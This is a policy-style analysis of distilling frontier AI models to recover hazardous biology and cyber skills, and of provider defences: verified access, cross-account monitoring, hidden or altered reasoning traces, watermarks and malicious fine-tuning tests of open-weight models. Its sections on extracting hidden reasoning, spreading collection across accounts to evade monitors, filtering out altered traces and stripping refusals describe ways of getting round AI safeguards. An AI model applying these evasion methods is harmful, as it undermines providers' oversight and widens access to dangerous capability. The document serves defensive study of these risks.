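A provider could block a dangerous field and the fields close to it. Anthropic more or less did this for biology in June, but lifted much of the block two months later because it hindered honest users. Everyday health questions and biology lessons now mostly get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still routed to an Opus model. Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development.

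This line is hard to draw more finely because harmless and harmful projects can share most of their steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure fall sharply.

In the chemistry experiments, training on introductory textbooks didn't help the student model, but training on detailed answers from the same branch of chemistry helped a lot. If biology is similar, explaining how cells work to students adds little risk, and most of the risk comes from detailed practical advice. Anthropic's August boundary roughly follows this division, although the company drew it with direct misuse in mind. A direct test would be to train an open model only on answers that the classifier allows, then measure how much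 of the performance gap it recovers. Anthropic has the classifier and the teacher models, and its staff helped develop the method.

Blocking the neighbouring field is much less practical in cyber than in biology, because in cyber that field is ordinary programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models block "most cyber work", but customers can still use those models to review code and repair known flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) accepts that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defenders.

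### Access for people the provider has checked

Strict filters on public models leave professionals without tools they need, so Anthropic and OpenAI give verified users versions with looser filters. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
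| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic works with the US government to review each applicant for the highest tier.

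The programme also limits who sees the model's output. A security firm that uses Claude for clients needs separate approval, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. These rules close off one way for hazardous answers to reach unvetted people.

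Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program serves a similar purpose for biology. By August, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its life sciences access scheme, which it was setting up with the US government. Mythos 5.2 is now open to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification for either cyber or life sciences.

OpenAI's access rules for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences, are separate from those for its ordinary models. *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (Axios, 2026) reports that selected business customers got access in April, and *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from June. OpenAI's *Request access* asks applicants to show a public benefit, name a person responsible for safety, tightly control which staff can use the model,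 and complete a government ID check.

The terms for the ordinary models are also strict. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation may use the model only for the work in its approved application. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, appoint someone to watch for insider threats, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

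A large drug company can meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory can, and a biologist without an institution can't apply for either OpenAI scheme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers". When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August, biologists and chemists who accepted still had to use its Opus-class models.

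Verified access makes it harder to collect the most hazardous answers, because fewer people can request them and the provider knows who they are. But a scientific career doesn't prove good intentions. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, adds that the case involved multiple accounts. Verification also doesn't restrict the harmless questions used to train the chemistry student models, since anyone can ask a public model many of them.

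### Patterns across many accounts

Distillation is hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variants, all seeking the same narrow skill. Investigators therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods or synchronised activity, and for repetitive requests concentrated on skills valuable for training.

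The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief explains why the content of requests is weak evidence of distillation. It describes five common distillation methods, three of which have the teacher model write out, criticise or grade reasoning. All five also have innocent uses. A student may want a fully worked solution, and developers routinely have one model grade another's answers. The Forum therefore calls detection "a significant technical challenge". It adds that the skill an actor targets may depend on the student model's purpose, so somebody planning cyberattacks might concentrate on coding.

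The brief gives companies a shared vocabulary, but no detection rates and no procedure for passing on suspicions. Anthropic already sends technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, and reports from other companies helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. Such sharing works best against a large operation that uses several providers and leaves the same traces at each. Someone who collects one small dataset from a single provider may leave nothing for a second company to match.

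### Five thousand exchanges out of sixteen million

The main chemistry experiment used about 5,000 questions and answers. Set against the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, that is:

5,000 / 16,000,000 = 0.0003125, or about 0.03 percent

The chemistry dataset's 5,000 exchanges amount to roughly one for every 3,200 in the three campaigns combined. Even the smallest campaign, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, was thirty times the size of the dataset. A provider's success in catching campaigns this large is very little evidence that it would notice 5,000 exchanges on one subject.

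The subject of a collection also affects how visible it is. Coding requests are so common that a copying campaign stands out among them only if it is enormous or obviously coordinated. Fewer customers ask about a single branch of chemistry or virology, and classifiers already screen for those subjects, so each request in a small collection there would be more conspicuous.

The harder problem is telling it apart from honest work. Let b be the share of customers who are collecting data for a hazardous student model, d the share of them that a monitor flags, and f the share of all other customers that it flags by mistake. Then:

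Share of flags that are correct = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose that 10 customers in a million are collecting training data, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of them and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9 of the collectors and about 1,000 other customers, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be correct. A large company could investigate a thousand accounts, but the investigators would mostly find chemists and students asking harmless questions, and the nine real cases would look much the same. To tell them apart, the investigators would need to know who the customers were and why they were asking.

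Collecting agent trajectories is easier to notice than collecting written answers, because even a few hundred useful trajectories, as in CTF-Dojo, can take tens of thousands of requests. Those requests also concern hacking, which the providers' cyber classifiers are meant to detect. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch the collection of training data for cyber than for biology, but it matters less for cyber because open models can already act as teachers.

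### Whether a small collection is worth catching

A collection of outputs small enough to go unnoticed may also be too small to give the student model much capability. The Frontier Model Forum's brief lends this some support, since the Forum expects a student's ability to depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains. The chemistry student models also remained well short of their teacher.

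But the size of the dataset doesn't seem to be the main reason they fell short. On some tasks, the gains levelled off after 500 examples, so a far larger collection of the same harmless answers might have added little. Copying only part of the teacher's capability can also be enough if the teacher is well beyond the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A better reason to doubt the value of a small collection is that the attacker could wait a few months for a better open model, at least in fields where open models trail closed ones by as little as they do in cyber.

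That makes deterrence easier, because a provider doesn't have to catch everyone if the prize is modest and getting caught is costly. Let G be the value of the finished student to the attacker, c the cost of trying, L the loss from getting caught, and d the chance that the provider catches the attacker in time. The attempt isn't worthwhile if:

d > (G − c) / (G + L)

If a successful attacker gains G = 100 and each attempt costs c = 10, the provider must detect more than 90 percent of attempts to make them unprofitable when the attacker loses nothing by being caught. That threshold falls to 45 percent if the loss from being caught, L, is 100, and to 9 percent if L is 900. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a larger penalty greatly reduces the detection rate needed. Losing an account matters less to a person who needs the model once than to a company that wants to copy each new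 release.

Identity checks can raise the penalty for collecting training data, since a provider can report a named person to the authorities. It isn't clear how much they would raise it for someone who asked only harmless questions, because an investigator would have evidence that the person broke the terms of use but perhaps not the law. Identity checks also make a banned account harder to replace. If an attacker can start again after every ban, and each attempt has an independent 90 percent chance of failing, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

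The formula also assumes that detection comes in time. Banning an attacker doesn't remove the answers they have already saved, and in chemistry about 1,000 answers were enough to matter. OpenAI took four weeks to stop the July campaign after first noticing it. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the student model came out, but MiniMax had already made millions of exchanges. For small collections, a more useful figure would be the number of answers a person can gather before the provider acts, which neither company's disclosures include.

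### Privacy and competition law

Monitoring across accounts requires the provider to keep what customers write. Anthropic now stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days by default, even when a business reaches them through another company's cloud. It has promised to log every time a person looks at this data, to delete it after that period in almost all cases, and not to train on it. A drug company may still not want another firm to hold its unpublished research for a month.

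Anthropic plans to let customers keep the records in their own infrastructure and to run its automated monitoring there. This would better protect confidential work, but detecting distillation depends on comparing customers with one another, which may be harder if each customer's records are stored separately. Suspicion would also fall mostly on scientists, because they are the people who ask thousands of detailed questions about one subject.

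Sharing information between providers raises a second legal problem, because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their customers and forbids many agreements to refuse someone service. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of fraudulent accounts or suspicious network addresses fits the description of cyber threat information fairly well.

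A joint blacklist of customers fits it less well, especially if they are competitors whom the providers would like to exclude for commercial reasons. Information about who is asking what about which subject would help most against a small collector, but it is also the most sensitive to share. Companies could reduce the legal risk by reporting suspicions to a government body and each deciding for itself whom to ban.

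### Data that other people already hold

An attacker can also train on answers that someone else requested. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties "remains an elusive vector". Those who sell or publish these conversations may be ordinary customers who collected them for their own work, so their accounts may not look suspicious.

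Researchers also publish large datasets of model outputs for good reasons, and many of the experiments on reasoning traces depended on these datasets. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues released their Gemini traces, so anyone can still train on them regardless of what Google now hides.

Second-hand data is more useful to a company that wants general ability than to a group that wants one dangerous skill, because the buyer gets only the questions other people asked. Those probably include a lot of programming and very little specialised virology. The answers may also come from an older teacher model. Still, a set of harmless laboratory questions from one research group could be narrow and detailed, and neither the group nor the provider would have had reason to treat it as hazardous.

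Contracts can discourage resale, and Anthropic's rule that a verified firm's clients see only finished work means fewer people hold the model's raw answers on hacking. But once those answers circulate, the provider can't stop anyone from reading them, so any further protection has to come from what the model writes in the first place.

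## Hiding reasoning and altering outputs so that they teach less

A provider that can't tell which customers are copying its model can still control what every customer receives. It can withhold the most instructive part of the output, usually the reasoning trace, or alter the output so that people can still use it but a student model learns little from it. Large providers already withhold reasoning. Altering outputs is still mostly a research idea, tested mainly on mathematics.

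### What exact reasoning adds to a summary

OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the exact text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, tested whether this protects cyber skill from distillation. An Astra-class model, from the company's flagship line, did programming and defensive security work. The researchers then trained two copies of the same student model on this work, one on the reasoning summaries and the other on the exact text, and gave both a little reinforcement learning.

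The table gives the scores, in percent, of students with the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. The scores come from a Japanese news site's article, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
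| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Students trained on exact traces scored higher than those trained on summaries in all four comparisons. But on both tests, the student trained on summaries and then with reinforcement learning beat the student trained only on exact traces. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to slow an attacker who can run reinforcement learning, but not stop them.

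The result also reversed when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench, and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6 percent, possibly because long traces had taught it to reason at length and it ran out of tokens. An attacker who runs the student privately can usually raise the limit, so this reversal offers defenders little protection.

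The teacher did only programming and defensive work, yet ExploitBench measures how well a model attacks software. OpenAI concludes that large numbers of exact traces from authorised work can teach skills beyond that work, much as harmless chemistry answers helped with weapons tasks. However, the experiment compares two trained students, so it shows what exact traces add to summaries but not how much cyber skill either student gained overall. It also used a single starting model, though OpenAI says it will test other students and training methods. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, whatever the safety benefit.

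Hiding reasoning would not have prevented the chemistry result, because those student models learned from finished answers. It matters most when the method is hard to infer from the final output, as in long agent tasks.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from the answer

Even for mathematics, a summary of a closed model's reasoning may reveal more than it seems to. In a method they call trace inversion, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write plausible reasoning from only a question, an answer and a summary. The reconstruction only has to be good enough to teach a student model, so it can differ from the closed model's actual reasoning.

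The test used GPT-5 mini, a closed model, with Qwen2.5 7B as the student. The reconstructing model had learned from an open reasoning model, either the full DeepSeek-R1 or a weak version with 1.5 billion parameters. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and JEEBench covers mathematics, physics and chemistry.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
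|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with R1's help | 77.6% | 42.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's own traces | 79.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with the weak model's help | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

Training on the reconstructed reasoning improved on the untrained student by 6.4 points in mathematics and 14.0 on JEEBench, but added nothing in programming. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a rise from 56.8 to 77.6 percent on MATH500, which overstates what an attacker would gain because the lower score comes from a student that had been made worse by training on answers and summaries.

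The attacker in this experiment also did not need the closed model. R1 is open, it scored about the same as GPT-5 mini on MATH500 (91.6 against 92.0 percent), and the student learned slightly more from R1's own traces. The rows with the weak model are a better test of copying from a stronger teacher. Training on reconstructed reasoning clearly beat training on the weak model's own traces, so the closed model's answers helped. But the student finished only 2.0 points above its starting score on MATH500 and lost 3.3 points in programming.

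Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be more useful when the closed model is far ahead of any open one. They didn't test that case, which matters most for misuse, and they may be wrong about it. If an open model can't do a task, a reconstructing model trained on the open model's reasoning may be unable to fill in the missing steps either, because it can write convincing reasoning from the question to the answer only if it can roughly work out how to solve the task.

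The summaries also helped the attacker. In another test, R1 stood in for the closed model and the attacker had only the weak model's help. The student scored 71.8 percent on MATH500 when the attacker had summaries and 66.4 percent, below its untrained score, when it didn't. Providers could make reconstruction harder by removing summaries as well, but customers would then see no reasoning at all.

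### Keeping the hidden text from leaking

Outsiders have repeatedly got closed models to reveal reasoning that the provider meant to hide, as in the July campaign that OpenAI disrupted. OpenAI's latest safeguards include training the model to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning and screening both requests and outputs.

To measure progress, OpenAI used six AI models as attackers. The models could adapt their approach after each response but had only the information available to an outside customer. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports the average success rates for the two versions.

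| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and the safeguards both changed between the two versions, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra, which would allow a cleaner comparison.

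At a success rate of 0.2 percent, an attacker can still succeed by trying many times. If attempts were independent, collecting 1,000 traces would take about 500,000 of them, compared with fewer than 2,000 at 54 percent. Half a million suspicious requests would be far easier to notice, and OpenAI already acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds an approach that works can repeat it until the provider blocks it. The average also covers only known kinds of attack, so it is weak evidence of how often a new kind would succeed.

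Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a similar improvement, citing early evidence that the company's own methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This is a serious obstacle for a company that needs millions of exchanges, but it may not be for a group that needs a few thousand. A 99 percent cut to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February would still leave 160,000.

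### Choosing words that make a student worse

A provider that wants customers to see the reasoning could alter it instead. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the goal as two conditions:

Student's accuracy after normal traces − student's accuracy after altered traces > δ

Teacher's normal accuracy − teacher's accuracy with altered traces ≤ ε

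Here δ is a large loss for the student and ε a small loss for the teacher.

Antidistillation sampling tries to meet both conditions while the teacher is choosing each token. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, wanted tokens that the teacher could plausibly have written anyway but that would harm a student trained on them. Since a provider doesn't know which student an outsider will train, it uses a stand-in called a proxy student. For each possible next token, let p be the teacher's probability and Δ the rate at which training on that token would raise the proxy's loss on a chosen test. The teacher then picks tokens in proportion to this weight:

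Weight = exp(log p / τ + λ × Δ)

The temperature, τ, controls how random the teacher's outputs are, and λ controls the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the defence has no effect.

Suppose τ and λ are both 1 and there are three possible tokens:

| Token | Normal probability | Δ | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 60% | −0.5 | 0.364 | 35.4% |
| Acceptable alternative | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.658 | 63.9% |
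| Out of place | 0.1% | 2 | 0.007 | 0.7% |

The teacher is now most likely to output the acceptable alternative, a change that a reader would hardly notice. But the out-of-place token has also become seven times more likely. Its probability is now 0.7 percent, so a trace of several thousand tokens would contain dozens of such tokens.

Calculating Δ directly would mean retraining and retesting the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by making a second copy of the proxy and shifting its weights slightly in the direction that raises its loss. If this worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original does, then training on that token would push a student the same way. The provider runs both copies once for each token it generates and uses the difference:

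Δ ≈ [log p(token, worsened copy) − log p(token, original copy)] / size of the shift

In the experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and the proxy and the student came from different families, Qwen and Llama. At a setting where the teacher still answered 70 percent of problems correctly, training on its traces made the student worse than it was before. Making the teacher write more randomly had the same effect only when its accuracy fell to 20 percent.

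A talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI gives a milder example. With the teacher's accuracy at 80 percent, the student's fell from 62 to about 45 percent. Most of the teacher's text looked reasonable, but references to XML-RPC, a computer protocol, appeared in problems about schoolchildren's money. The speaker acknowledged an attacker could probably get round the method by filtering.

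*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that the method is practical only if the teacher stays accurate. It describes a setting where the student's accuracy drops by about 40 percent but the teacher's also drops by about 20 percent, a loss few customers would accept.

### Changing the teacher or editing its traces

Later methods try to preserve the teacher's performance. Defensive output generation (DOGe), introduced in 2025, retrains the teacher's final layer so that all its output is hard for other models to learn from. Ma and colleagues call DOGe effective but note that its text is sometimes unnatural and that the provider can't adjust the strength of the defense without retraining. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026) found that DOGe's traces could jump between topics or repeat themselves in different words. They didn't compare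 its accuracy with that of their own method because DOGe requires retraining.

Ma and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and have a second language model rewrite each finished trace, keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. In the simplest version, they tell this model to make the trace less useful for training. In a stronger version, another model proposes instructions, and the researchers keep those that most reduce the performance of a set of proxy students. This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or rose. The rewriting model may have caused the rise by correcting some of the teacher's mistakes. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly.

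Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead. Earlier research had found that a few sentences in a trace strongly influence what follows, often those that set out a plan or express doubt. The first version of their method, TraceGuard, finds many of these by looking for openings such as "Wait" and "Hmm". A newer version looks at which earlier sentences the model attends to as it reasons. The deletions leave most of the calculation for readers but remove the examples of planning and self-correction that a student model would learn from.

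Their comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, used the same teacher as Savani and colleagues and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 20.9% |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 60.0% | 16.2% |
| Antidistillation sampling, middle setting | 53.7% | 15.5% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 46.9% | 14.3% |
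| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences deleted | 66.9% | 18.2% |
| TraceGuard, up to 20 sentences deleted | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences deleted | 66.9% | 15.8% |

Even at its weakest setting, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 6.9 points and the student's by only 4.7. TraceGuard can't lower the teacher's accuracy, because it edits the trace after the teacher has produced its answer. But its strongest setting removed about a third of the text and lowered the student's accuracy by only 5.1 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the same setting lowered the student's accuracy by 11.0 points, to 38.2 percent.

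The 61.3 percent from Ma and colleagues isn't comparable with the figures in this table. It is the largest effect they reported, and they measured it on different student models. Hartman and colleagues didn't include trace rewriting in their comparison.

An attacker can also adapt to any of these defences. *The Distillation Game* (2026) observes that researchers usually test them against an attacker who trains on every trace equally, but a real attacker could discard the bad traces or concentrate on the most useful ones. Oddly worded traces are the easiest to discard, which is why Hartman and colleagues try to make their changes hard to detect. Trace inversion avoids the altered traces because it ignores the visible reasoning and needs only correct answers.

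Another proposal, which Hartman and colleagues mention, is to have a model give less varied answers to similar questions from different accounts. A single user would see nothing unusual. This could hurt a copier who spreads collection over many accounts, because much of the variety that student models learn from seems to come from different solutions to the same question.

### Watermarks that show copying afterwards

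A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it happened by using a watermark, a small, harmless behavior that a student model learns from the teacher's text. Ma and colleagues use their rewriting model to plant an association between a trigger and a target in the traces, so that a student trained on them tends to produce the target when given the trigger. The provider can then prompt a suspected copy with the trigger and check whether it produces the target.

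A good watermark must show up reliably in copies and almost never in other models, without making the teacher or the student less accurate. Many older methods look for slight shifts in how often a model uses certain tokens. These shifts can occur by chance, so an accused company can plausibly deny copying. An arbitrary association is harder to attribute to chance. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 percent chance of producing each of three targets, it would produce all three only once in a million tests. Ma and colleagues report that a few questions are enough to detect copies reliably, with essentially no false alarms.

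A watermark can show that a model trained on marked text, but not who collected the text or whether they broke the provider's terms. The developer might have used a public dataset that somebody else gathered. Zhang and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether watermarks would survive the reconstruction of reasoning followed by further training.

The main limit of watermarking against misuse is that the provider must be able to query the student model. It can query a company's published model, so a watermark could help settle accusations such as those against Moonshot. In principle, a provider could also use different watermarks for different subjects, which would help show whether a student had trained on the provider's answers about security. But the provider couldn't test a student that a malicious group kept private, and the harm might already have happened by the time anyone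 recovered the model.

### What honest users lose

Hidden reasoning makes AI agents harder to supervise. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace errors in complicated automated work. O'Shei concedes that a model's written reasoning isn't fully reliable, but says it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who sees only the agent's actions may not notice a mistake until the agent has done damage, such as deleting files.

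This is a strong objection, though customers can still see the agent's commands and a summary. The provider could also monitor the full reasoning and warn the customer of trouble, but the customer would have to trust that monitoring, and the provider knows less than the customer does about what the agent was supposed to do. Giving verified organisations the exact traces would help them directly, but the traces could then leak from more places.

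OpenAI's new protections also burden developers who build on its models. Newer models discard their earlier reasoning if a developer's software changes a previous part of the conversation, for instance by shortening an old result to save space. The model must then redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. Developers can avoid this by only adding to the conversation or by using OpenAI's own tool for compressing it, but some will have to redesign their software.

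Filters meant to catch extraction also block some legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic puts the rate at under 0.1 percent and still charges for the requests it blocks. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100,000 wrongly blocked requests. OpenAI's report gives no figure for its own rate.

Altering the reasoning could be worse for users than hiding it, because they know a summary leaves something out but may not realise that a trace has been altered. If its moments of doubt have been removed, they may think the model was surer than it was. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases where antidistillation sampling kept the answer correct but made the reasoning incoherent, with meaningless tokens or a mixture of languages. It therefore recommends judging a defence by how readable and usable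 its traces are as well as by the teacher's accuracy. The paper's own method produces cleaner text.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a system meant to spare honest users. It answers ordinary requests normally and switches to a style that works poorly as training data when it detects a malicious one. The defence therefore depends on the detector, and someone distilling the model with only harmless questions would probably get normal answers.

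### Whether the results hold outside mathematics

Most of these experiments used small student models and school or competition mathematics. Hartman and colleagues cite other research showing that the strength of such defences varies by task, so there is no good reason to assume they would be equally strong for biology or cyber.

Mathematics also suits this kind of defence unusually well, because a provider can delete or reword much of the reasoning and still return the right answer. When a user asks for a laboratory procedure, the steps are the answer, so changing them enough to mislead a student model could ruin an honest scientist's experiment. Leaving them intact gives the student model the same kind of text that worked in the chemistry study.

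Similarly, when an agent does security work, the provider can hide or alter what it writes between commands, but the commands have to work. In the Linux experiment, students trained without the teacher's reasoning solved fewer practice tasks, but still more than half. Protecting the reasoning would have made the students weaker but left them with most of the skill.

The designs allow a more targeted defence. In antidistillation sampling, the provider chooses the test on which the proxy should get worse, so it could choose a test of a hazardous skill instead of mathematics. The altered answers might then remain useful to most customers but still make a student model worse at weapons work. None of these studies tried this. It would need a good automatic measure of the hazardous skill, which the chemistry researchers struggled to build even for scoring finished answers.

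If altering outputs worked, it might work better against attackers in biology than in cyber, where they could quickly find that training had made the student model worse and throw out the bad data. But an honest biologist who received an altered answer by mistake might not notice the problem either, and could waste months on procedures that fail.

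## Including distillation in worst-case tests before release

The developer of an open-weight model can't add protections after release, as the provider of a closed model can, so it has to find out beforehand how dangerous the model could become. Ordinary safety tests measure the model with its refusals in place, but attackers can remove them. In malicious fine-tuning, the developer acts as the attacker and trains the model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b.

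### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The researchers assumed that the attacker had machine learning expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, which did not noticeably reduce its general ability. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it with reinforcement learning on public and internal sets of biology questions. The table compares the resulting model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other open-weight models.

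| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better, even before the extra training |
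| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to removing refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on long answers about threats, but not on finding errors in protocols. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, so the table probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

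For the cyber tests, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor use of time, which its original training was already meant to fix.

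An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate what that would achieve, the researchers fitted a curve to the success rates they had measured:

Share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α is lower when repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but that many attempts on a live network would probably alert the defenders.

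These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open models but did not substantially advance it. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

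### Whether OpenAI tested distillation

OpenAI used stronger closed models at two points in the training. In biology, it used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to identify them. This differs from ordinary distillation because gpt-oss was not trained to imitate o3's own answers to biology questions.

The cyber experiment did include ordinary distillation. The researchers ran an internal precursor to o3 on practice challenges, kept its successful attempts and fine-tuned gpt-oss on them. This did not improve gpt-oss's score, even when gpt-oss first reworded the attempts to be closer to its own style.

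This is good evidence that those trajectories added little to that student, but weak evidence about distillation in general. gpt-oss already had extensive training as an agent, and in the Feyospace experiments a model that started strong gained much less than a weaker one. The practice challenges were also easier than the professional ones in the final test. In biology, Wallace and colleagues describe no training on a stronger model's answers or reasoning. They used o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up a task, and do not discuss what later, stronger teachers could add.

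Outside experts reviewed the method before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) says that OpenAI created the planted-error data after METR recommended training data closer to the protocol test. The review was narrow because OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights.

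METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came to those thresholds. The review excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the new weights.

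### What other developers have done

Few developers of open-weight models have reported tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, and only the documentation for gpt-oss included results from tests run after deliberate tampering. They caution that other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

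Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, provides the best-documented example from 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It found that they offered no new uplift over existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models. The company published no scores, so readers can't check how close the comparison was.

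This test measured the effect of making a model willing to help, but not how much more capable an attacker could make it. Thinking Machines does not describe training the model in hazardous fields or using a stronger model as a teacher. However, the company's own final training phase for Inkling included data generated by open models such as Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

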